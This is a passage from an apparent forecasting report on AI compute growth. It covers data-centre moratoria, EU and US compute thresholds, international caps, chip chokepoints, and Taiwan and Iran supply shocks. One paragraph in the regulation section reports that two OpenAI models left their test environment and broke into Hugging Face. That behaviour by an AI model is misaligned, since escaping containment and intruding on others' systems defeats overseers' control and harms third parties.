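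A single vote can determine how long a pause lasts. The Memphis city council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie, then voted 7 to 5 for a 135-day moratorium, about a quarter as long.

### The Texas pause

Texas has more data centres than any state except Virginia, and SemiAnalysis expects it to supply close to 30% of the capacity that the United States adds in 2028. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes how Abbott then changed course before his re-election campaign. In June he ordered that data centres pay the full cost of the grid equipment they need. On 3 August he stopped new grid connections until the grid operator, ERCOT, had audited every project, and on 21 September he stopped environmental permits as well.

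TechSpot reported that the August order exempted projects that generate their own power. The September order closed much of that route because on-site generators need environmental permits, but it was not a complete freeze. Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. Foxhall (2026) reports in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* that the state's environmental agency replied that it was complying.

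Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports BloombergNEF's warning that the Texas grid audit alone could cost projects up to $15 billion. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, published two days before the November elections, expected the backlash to do little harm in 2027, because about three quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 largest states was already under construction. They were more worried about 2028, when they expected the country to add 62.2 GW, most of which builders had not started.

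Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passed new protections. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Texas then resumed reviewing permits while Abbott was still in office, Rains reported on 18 November in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (2026).

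The table gives an upper limit on how much capacity the permit freeze could remove from 2028. It assumes that Texas would have added 18 GW evenly over the year and that every site is delayed by the full length of the pause.

| Permits in Texas | Months lost | Capacity pushed out of 2028 | Share of US additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further pause after November 2026 | 2 | 3 GW | 5% |
| New pause from mid-January to the end of the legislative session in May | 6.5 | 10 GW | 16% |
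| New pause until new laws take effect in late summer | 9.5 | 14 GW | 23% |

The real losses would be smaller, since some sites already have their permits and others can do different work while they wait. Even so, one state's pause could matter more than 300 local moratoria. A model based on the governor's party would also have wrongly predicted both the start of the pause, which a Republican ordered, and its easing after a Democrat won. Barkin and colleagues found that the candidates for governor who wanted a pause were split about evenly between the parties.

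They worry much less about candidates who only want data centres to meet conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades or publishing water use. Energy is about 10% of a training cluster's cost in the Institute for Progress's breakdown, so conditions that raised the price of power by 30% would add about 3% to the total. State tax breaks matter even less for total compute. S&P Global (2026) cites a report that Ohio loses at least $150 million a year through its data-centre incentives. That is tiny beside the industry's capital spending, although ending the incentives might move some projects to other states.

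*ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that the pause could also change ERCOT's own long-term forecast of electricity demand. If it does, forecasters who start from figures like ERCOT's, as Epoch AI did in 2024, and then subtract the effect of the pause will count that effect twice.

### Why a delay differs from a cancellation

Suppose companies plan to open 10 GW of data centres at the start of one year, and 20% of that capacity slips by two years. The table compares this delay with cancelling the same 20%.

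| Year | Planned capacity | Running if 20% is two years late | Running if 20% is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GW | 8 GW | 8 GW |
| 2 | 10 GW | 8 GW | 8 GW |
| 3 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 8 GW |
| 4 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 8 GW |
| Total shortfall | – | 4 GW-years | 8 GW-years |

A two-year delay and a cancellation of the same 2 GW look identical for the first two years, so early data on missing capacity can't distinguish them. After that, no more capacity is lost to the delay, while the cancellation loses another 2 GW-years every year.

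The difference shrinks if the same thing happens to every year's projects in a fast-growing industry. If a share s of each year's capacity arrives d years late, and total capacity grows by a factor g each year, then

share of capacity missing = s × (1 − g^(−d))

If 20% of capacity slips by two years and capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, the starting rate in Europe 2031's forecast, 16% of capacity is missing at any time, nearly as much as the 20% lost to cancellation. At 1.25-fold a year, the forecast's final rate, only 7% is missing. Repeated delays therefore reduce capacity most when the industry is growing fastest.

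A site that opens late opens with newer chips. If computing power per watt grows by a factor of 1.35 each year, 2 GW of capacity that opens two years late has about 1.8 times the computing power it would have had on the original date. The owner of a site that opened on time could also install the newer chips, but would have to buy chips twice.

Losing power capacity also doesn't always reduce compute by the same amount. If chips are scarcer than power, a company can send the chips meant for a late site to another that has room for them. If 2 GW of sites are late and 1.5 GW of their chips can be installed elsewhere, the loss is 0.5 GW. If power becomes the tightest limit by 2030, as Epoch AI expected, there will be less spare room, and a moratorium of the same size will reduce compute more than it would today.

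## Regulation that responds to AI progress

Tariffs and tax credits mostly have causes outside AI, so a forecaster can set their values first and then calculate their effect on compute. Laws on AI models are harder to handle because governments pass them in response to what the models can do. More capable systems alarm the public and officials, which leads to laws that change how much compute developers use or which models they release. Those changes affect how capable the next systems are, and so how much alarm they cause.

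An incident in July 2026 shows part of this loop. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office, which supervises model developers for the EU, to use its powers more actively. The power to fine developers took effect on 2 August, a date the EU had fixed two years earlier, but the incident gave politicians a reason to demand its use.

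The loop usually slows progress, since faster progress brings more alarm and stricter rules, but it can also speed progress up. A government that sees advanced AI as a source of national power may respond to a breakthrough by giving one project more chips, as in the second ending of AI 2027. Developers may hurry to release models before a deadline if the rules for existing models are looser. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs.

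A forecaster who ignores that faster growth makes regulation more likely will overestimate the chance of very fast growth. Suppose the largest training run is equally likely to grow 5-fold or 3-fold a year, and a strict law would freeze its size for the whole of the third year. If the law has a 60% chance of passing when growth is fast and a 10% chance when it is slow, the expected run after three years is 45 times today's, and the chance of a 125-fold increase is 20%. If the forecaster instead uses the law's average 35% chance of passing in both cases, the expected increase is 55-fold and the chance of a 125-fold increase is 32.5%.

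### Rules on training, release and use

Whether a law bends the compute trend depends mostly on the stage of a model's life that it covers.

| Rule | Effect on training compute | Effect on the models people can use |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the FLOP in a training run | Stops growth in the largest run, though total compute can keep growing | Slower improvement once developers reach the cap |
| Licence to train | Delays large runs | Delay |
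| Duty to report runs above a threshold | Close to none | Close to none |
| Tests before release, or a power to block release | None at first; less investment later if blocked models earn nothing | Immediate delay |
| Limits on particular uses | Small, through lower demand | Changes only in the regulated uses |

Only caps and licences act directly on training. A release rule mainly widens the gap between the models companies have and those they sell. If regulators delayed every release by three months while effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the newest public models would have about half the effective compute of the newest finished ones. A forecaster who judged progress from public models would see a delay that had not occurred inside the companies.

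Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly, so keeping a model in-house isn't a sure way to avoid the law.

Rules on how AI is used have had little chance to affect compute so far. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies need in order to comply, and in May 2026 the EU postponed the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, now lists start dates of December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

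### The EU threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but the law doesn't limit the size of the training run.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan,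 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The threshold quickly became outdated. When the EU settled the law in December 2023, the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading models now use roughly 10²⁷, about 20 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Forecasters should expect similar gaps elsewhere. If a law takes two years to apply and training compute grows 5-fold a year, the largest runs will by then be 25 times the size of those that prompted the law.

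The European Commission can change the threshold for "systemic" AI models on its own, without a new vote in Parliament. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

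### American law

The United States has no general federal limit on training or releasing AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework used the same threshold.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, fill part of the gap. Both laws also set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. They require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither caps training compute.

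Members of Congress proposed several replacements for state AI laws in 2026. A bipartisan House draft would override those laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Another House bill could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The strictest proposal, a Senate draft from September, would give developers a legal duty to take care to prevent harm and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would also override state laws. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still calling for federal legislation.

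These bills could raise or lower a forecast of AI progress. A federal law that replaced state rules with weaker ones would remove an obstacle, while a power to block models would add one. Training compute would not change much at first in either case, because the drafts concentrate on safety duties and model release.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that a proposed 10²⁵ FLOP cutoff would burden small developers more than large ones. Simple arithmetic supports him. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. If complying with the law cost $2 million per model, it would add 14% to the cost of that run but only 0.14% to the cost of a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The rule would hardly change the trend in the largest runs, but it could slow the companies behind the leaders or lead them to keep their runs just below the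 cutoff.

Companies might also slow down by agreement. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amodei called for the industry to do this, with outside evaluators and an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Without an exemption, competitors who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution. A forecaster who tracks only AI bills could miss such an exemption, even though it might affect the largest training runs more than any of those bills.

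### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will pass the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and between 45 and 148 will pass the threshold of 10²⁶ (90% intervals).

Their main source is Epoch AI's database of notable models, from which they use 296 models released between 2017 and 2023. The forecast has four steps:

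1. They project the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, based on Dean's forecast, and 6.3, the growth in training compute in the database. Dean's figure gets three times the weight.
2. They assign 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models.
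3. They assume that the year's largest run uses between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and divide the total among models of different sizes in the proportions seen since 2017. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%, the next tenfold band gets about 9%, and so on.
4. They draw models at random from each band until its compute runs out, count those above each threshold, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

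| Median forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Total above 10²⁷ FLOP by year's end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The third step explains why a fixed threshold catches more models every year. Each band gets about ten times the compute of the band below, but its models are also about ten times larger, so every band contains around 15 models a year. When the largest run grows 4-fold, the range between the threshold and the largest run widens by 0.6 of a band, which adds about nine models to the year's count. The medians follow this pattern, with the total above 10²⁵ rising by 22 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

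The forecast is close to the counts available so far. Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and the forecast was 23. By mid-April 2025 it had counted about 30, and a straight line between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025 gives 29. These are easy tests, because Kumar and Manning set the size of the largest 2024 model from the data and the second check covers less than four months. Later years are harder to check because developers now disclose so little about training.

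Kumar and Manning warn that their totals are not the number of models the EU will regulate. Some models are available only in China, and image generators may not count as general-purpose AI. But the law may also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The rules could also discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold, an effect that the forecast leaves out.

If all 165 models in the median forecast for 2028 came under the Act, the EU's 36 evaluators would have more than four each. The Commission would have to hire more staff, ask less of smaller models or raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning test an alternative, a threshold that moves with the largest training run. It would cover about 15 new models a year, which would keep the workload steady, but a model could drop out of the rules merely because a rival had trained a larger one.

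Better algorithms cause a second problem by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls 3-fold a year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, while missing new models as capable as those that worried lawmakers when they set it.

### Forecasts that change policy

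Governments chose compute as a legal test partly because of forecasts like the ones in this report. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the history. Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI established the scaling laws, and later work showed how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Compute became the simplest measure of how advanced a model was. The policy scholar Ben Buchanan then argued that compute was also America's most durable advantage, because advanced chips come from few places and officials can control their export. Export controls and reporting thresholds followed.

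A forecast can therefore change the trend it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies adopted it as a shared schedule, and it became partly self-fulfilling. Compute forecasts have had a similar effect on investors, but they also gave governments a reason to restrict some countries' access to chips, which makes the trend less likely to continue there.

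Gupta and Reddie think this reliance on compute is a mistake. Armed forces don't need a huge language model to build a dangerous system. Ukraine uses small models on Nvidia hardware roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Chinese companies have also trained strong models on chips that complied with the export rules. Officials never defined the harm that the thresholds should prevent, so successive governments could use them as bargaining tools in industrial policy. Gupta and Reddie would base regulation on what a system can demonstrably do and how people intend to use it, using regularly updated tests.

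Supporters of compute rules had partly answered this critique two years earlier. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) describes massive compute as necessary for building the most advanced models, and recommends pairing compute rules with rules on the models themselves. It forecasts that restrictions would delay the spread of a given capability by only a few years. Kumar and Manning likewise treat a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine. This answers the critique for general-purpose models, which need large training runs, but not for small military systems.

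For a compute forecast, whether governments will keep using compute as a measure of danger matters more than whether it is a good one. Gupta and Reddie's point about missing definitions suggests that governments will keep changing the thresholds, so a forecast to 2030 shouldn't assume that today's will last.

### Limits agreed between states

If a country caps its own training runs, it risks falling behind its rivals, so a lasting cap probably requires an international agreement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such an agreement. States would ban training runs above a set size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the cap easier to evade. Each state would let others verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,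 which campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development.

Neither government announced a cap on training or inspections of data centres as a result of the US–China talks of autumn 2026. In September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said AI should be kept under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that promise.

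These talks therefore give a forecaster no reason to change the forecast of compute growth. The incident channel matters more for later forecasts, because the two governments could use it to tell each other quickly about a serious accident. Other countries have gone further in principle. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk's newsletter, Washington opposes international regulation.

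Barnett mainly argues that governments are losing the ability to impose such limits. Smuggling and ordinary sales spread chips to places that inspectors don't know about. Researchers are learning to train one model across many small, separate sites. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, it can't prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. Some obstacles are reversible, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or recall a released model.

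Algorithmic progress also weakens a compute cap, even if everyone obeys it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, holding capability constant for three years would require lowering the cap to 1/27 of its original level. A forecaster who models a cap should therefore stop growth in the largest run's compute but let effective compute keep rising, unless the agreement also restricts research.

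Some trends work against Barnett's conclusion. Most AI compute sits in a few large data centres, and few factories make the chips, as Barnett acknowledges. The largest runs also need bigger sites, which satellites can see. Governments may become more willing to agree on a cap if alarm rises with capability, and there is a precedent in the intrusive nuclear inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted despite deep distrust. If willingness grows while a cap becomes harder to enforce, the chance of an effective agreement could rise for some years before it falls, so a constant annual probability would model it poorly.

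## Wars, supply chokepoints and alliances

A state that controls one stage of chip production can restrict other countries' compute supply on its own, and a war near where that stage takes place can reduce the supply for everyone. International political economy can help work out which states have this power, how far the damage would spread, and when allies will cooperate.

### Who controls the hubs

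In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States searched SWIFT's data for terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Few states have this power, because it requires both jurisdiction over a hub and agencies able to give orders to the firms that run it.

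The AI chip supply chain has several such hubs.

| Stage | Main suppliers | States that can restrict supply |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Netherlands; United States, through American parts |
| Making and packaging the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan; United States, through American tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korea and the United States |
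| Rare earths | Chinese mines and refineries | China |

The United States appears in three rows, although Micron is the only American supplier, because the foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The US government therefore decides which AI chips TSMC may make for Chinese customers, even though TSMC has its headquarters and most of its factories in Taiwan.

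Maps of the supply chain can therefore mislead. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 positions. Swiss companies hold nine of them, but only one of the nine is in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, but four are in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control.

American chipmakers have a similar problem. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that they buy 95% of their equipment and materials, worth about $27 billion a year, from American, European and Japanese companies. But *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports that only 68% of the total is made by those companies in those regions. The other 27 percentage points, about $7 billion, are made elsewhere, which a list of suppliers doesn't show.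 More than 5% of the total comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

Chokepoints work best for goods that few factories can make. *AI Supply Chains*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, notes that every Russian drone captured in Ukraine has contained foreign components, despite years of sanctions. A ban on lithography machines will probably leak much less than a ban on ordinary chips.

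### Chinese counter-controls

China has answered American export controls with its own. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. It began requiring licences to export seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs. In October 2025, ten days after the American rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, it announced that even foreign-made products containing traces of Chinese rare earths would need a licence.

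These measures help explain why the United States reversed its controls so often. Washington suspended the affiliates rule in November 2025 as part of a truce in which China suspended its October measures. When the US government promised to license the H20 again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Rare earths therefore played a part in two of the three quick reversals. A forecaster could treat a new American control as likely to last only if the United States can withstand China's probable response.

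China could also retaliate by restricting exports of more ordinary goods, such as printed circuit boards, on which manufacturers mount chips. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, estimates that China makes about half of the world's boards. AI servers need them, so an export ban could delay servers even when their chips are ready.

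### How a shortage spreads

Economists use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how a shortage spreads. Here is an invented economy with three industries, in billions of dollars. Each row shows where an industry's output goes, and each column shows what an industry pays for.

| | Chips | Computers | Services | Final customers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
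| Chips | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Computers | 10 | 0 | 190 | 200 | 400 |
| Services | 20 | 100 | 0 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Wages and profits | 70 | 200 | 810 | | |

Suppose a war cuts chip output by 30%. If industries can partly replace missing inputs, each industry's output falls by roughly the percentage shortage of an input times that input's share of the industry's costs. Chips are 25% of computer makers' costs, so their output falls 7.5%. Service firms buy no chips, but computers are 19% of their costs, so their output falls 1.4%. Computer makers also buy services, so their output then falls a little further. After a few more rounds, the losses settle at 7.9% for computers and 1.5% for services, and final customers' purchases fall by $29 billion from $1,080 billion.

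The result changes greatly if firms can't find substitutes.

| Assumption | Fall in computers | Fall in services | Loss to final customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries partly replace missing inputs | 7.9% | 1.5% | $29 billion (2.7%) |
| Computer makers can't replace chips | 30% | 5.7% | $110 billion (10%) |
| No industry can replace anything | 30% | 30% | $324 billion (30%) |

Calculated losses differ 11-fold even with the same table and the same cut. American chipmakers buy only about $1.4 billion of Chinese goods a year, so a calculation based on cost shares would make losing them look trivial. But if one of those goods has no substitute, losing it could stop a factory.

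In October 2026 Epoch AI published a model of this type. It traces chips through input-output tables to estimate the effects of a Taiwan crisis and of economic decoupling between the United States and China. Epoch found that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A likely reason is that manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy but only about a tenth of America's.

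The 2.7 figure is for whole economies, so a compute forecast shouldn't use it as China's share of the damage. In the Institute for Progress's scenario of a ban with some smuggling, American companies would get about 5.2 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and China 0.44 million. If Taiwan's factories stopped for a year, nearly all of the American supply would disappear. China would lose its smuggled chips but might keep 70% of its home production, or about 0.12 million. The United States would still have far more chips installed, but its supply of new ones would fall proportionally more than China's.

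Other measures of exposure also rank countries differently. An Oxford Economics index puts technologically advanced economies and Taiwan's neighbours at the top. Part of the disagreement comes from the tables, which show what industries bought in a past year and group very different products together, so a $450,000 AI server and a cheap laptop can fall under the same heading.

Some forecasters doubt that the data exist to build such a model for AI chips. Little is public about which Chinese companies rent which chips from which cloud providers. Nobody has measured well how easily buyers can replace one chip with another, and estimates of smuggling have very wide margins of error. This objection is stronger against models that follow chips from company to company than against models of whole economies, which start from official statistics, such as the tables linking many countries that the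 OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses. But models of whole economies still need an assumption about substitution, and the result in the example above depended on that assumption. Forecasters can use these models to find indirect dependence and to set a range for lost output, but nobody knows enough to give a reliable single figure.

### Models of a Taiwan crisis

A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report set out five paths for Taiwan over the next five years: war, blockade, heightened tensions, the status quo and reconciliation (Asia Business Daily, *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*). In the worst case, a Chinese invasion draws in the United States and costs the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global GDP (report text in Insurance Journal, 2026).

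| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | 60% lower | 75% lower outside China |
| Output of other industries that use chips, such as cars | 30% lower | 65% lower outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | Stops |
| US allies' tariffs on China | 25% | 50% |
| World GDP in the first year | 5% lower | 9.6% lower |
| China's GDP | 8.9% lower | 11% lower |
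| US GDP | 3.3% lower | 6.6% lower |

The GDP figures for the blockade come from Bloomberg's 2024 version of the study, as reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

Bloomberg assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in line with chip supply, as in the middle row of the invented example. It then uses input-output tables to estimate the effect on other industries, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers. It also adds lost trade and a shock to financial markets. For each industry, it counts only the larger of the chip and trade losses to avoid counting the same lost output twice.

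The war estimate could be too high because Bloomberg calculates the cost of a full year, to match its other studies, although it thinks a war lasting a few months is plausible. It could also be too low because it leaves out a Chinese ban on critical minerals, and Bloomberg warns that a collapse in AI investment could make the losses worse. If production stopped in every industry that depends on chips, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP. The estimate also relies on tables of trade in 2022, before most of the AI boom.

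Bloomberg assumes that the world would lose 62% of its most advanced logic chips without Taiwan. That figure is too low for AI chips, because TSMC's plants on the island do nearly all the leading-edge manufacturing and packaging. In January 2026, 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, came from Taiwan, according to the economics firm Chmura. If the world's stock of AI chips normally grows 2.3-fold a year and production stops for a year, the stock ends the year at about 43% of the level it would otherwise have reached. Any damage to the factories would extend the shortage beyond the war.

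A price-based model gives a smaller effect. *Decoupling Risks*, from the think tank ITIF (2025), cites an estimate by economists at the US International Trade Commission that a major disruption to chip trade with Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. At those prices, a fixed budget would buy 37% fewer chips, a loss equal to about six months of growth at 2.5 times a year. This estimate is reasonable for the many logic chips that other factories can make, but it is too optimistic for AI chips, because no price would bring in enough of them within a year.

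Exercises with real officials and executives can reveal reactions that models leave out. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin et al., 2023) describes a RAND tabletop exercise in which people from the US government and chip-dependent industries responded to a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan. The American side never gained an advantage, whether Taiwan resisted or not, and the players found no good short-term options. Supporting Taiwanese resistance risked economic turmoil that voters wouldn't tolerate for long. Most players didn't know how long replacement factories would take to build or what they would cost. CSIS's *Scared Strait* reports on similar exercises with hedge funds, banks and multinational companies, run to learn how firms would behave. These exercises suggest that a crisis could affect compute spending before any factory stops, if investors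 act on fear of a war.

Dependence on Taiwan may also affect the probability of war, which needs its own estimate. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, raise the possibility that ASML's machines could help deter an invasion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington cite the damage a war would do when making the case for stability to Beijing. Martin and colleagues add that the side better able to withstand a shortage has the upper hand. If so, new factories in Arizona would reduce the harm a war would do to the United States and could also make one less likely, while Chinese self-sufficiency would reduce the harm to China and could make a war more likely. A model that holds the annual chance of war fixed while each side builds factories would miss these effects.

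### The 2026 Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 gives forecasters a real supply shock to study. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The closure interrupted about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas supply and cut off about a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers. Iran closed the strait by force, without having a hub of the kind that Farrell and Newman describe, so a list of chokepoints should include places that a state can attack as well as firms that it can command.

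Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published on 10 April during a shaky ceasefire, predicted the effects of a long closure.

| Part of the supply chain | Risk of disruption, April forecast | Early evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Low | New chips' total computing power still growing about 2.5 times a year in Epoch AI's October estimate |
| Data centres in the US | Low | Gas prices stable by April |
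| Data centres elsewhere in Asia and in Europe | Medium | Gas prices up about 70% |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Iranian attacks on Amazon and Oracle sites |
| Investment from the Gulf | High | Saudi Arabia and the UAE said in March that their plans were unchanged |

Taiwan gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas, but the risk to its chip factories is low because TSMC can afford much higher power prices. Its electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Even if the price of power rose tenfold, electricity would take under 30% of revenue, and the company's operating margin is above 50%. TSMC could also pass some of the cost on to Nvidia, which has even higher margins. Chipmakers can also outbid most other users for helium, and South Korea said that it had enough to last through June. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*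 points out that the Gulf is also a major supplier of bromine, another material that chipmakers need.

The October estimate is consistent with this forecast, and its faint signs of a slowdown are only weak evidence of damage from the war. However, the test covers only one kind of shock, a shortage of cheap inputs that chipmakers could pay more for. A war over Taiwan would stop the supply of chips.

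Existing data centres were also well protected. Running an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year, while renting one out earns more than $15,000. Planned sites are more fragile, because a 10 to 20% increase in total costs could end some projects.

Before the Iran war, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were aiming for 8 to 10 GW of AI data centres, and Nvidia was due to supply up to 600,000 chips to the Saudi company Humain, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, the campus under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. In April the World Economic Forum (2026) expected a lasting slowdown as lenders charge more for the risk. The Middle East Institute expected the Gulf states to carry on, because AI is central to their economic plans. A simple test of the two views is whether the Abu Dhabi campus opens its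 first 200 MW in 2026, as planned.

The answer matters less for the world total than for the Gulf. Europe 2031 projects 370 GW of AI capacity by 2031, and 10 GW would be under 3% of that. Also, while chips are scarce, buyers elsewhere will take those that Gulf companies don't install.

The Gulf is also linked to AI through investment. Epoch AI estimates that Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, compared with worldwide AI capital spending of about $1 trillion. If $50 billion disappeared and nobody replaced it, spending would fall 5%, equivalent to about three weeks of growth in new chip capacity. The loss could still hurt individual companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been counting on Gulf money.

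Interest rates could have a larger effect. The Information argued in the war's second week that higher oil prices could raise inflation, and with it the cost of borrowing for the whole build-out. If that lowered the growth of AI spending from 1.7 times to 1.5 times for a year, companies would spend 12% less than they otherwise would. In April, a Moody's analyst said in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) that about $650 billion of American AI spending had been planned on the assumption of an intact supply chain.

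### Why controls depend on allies

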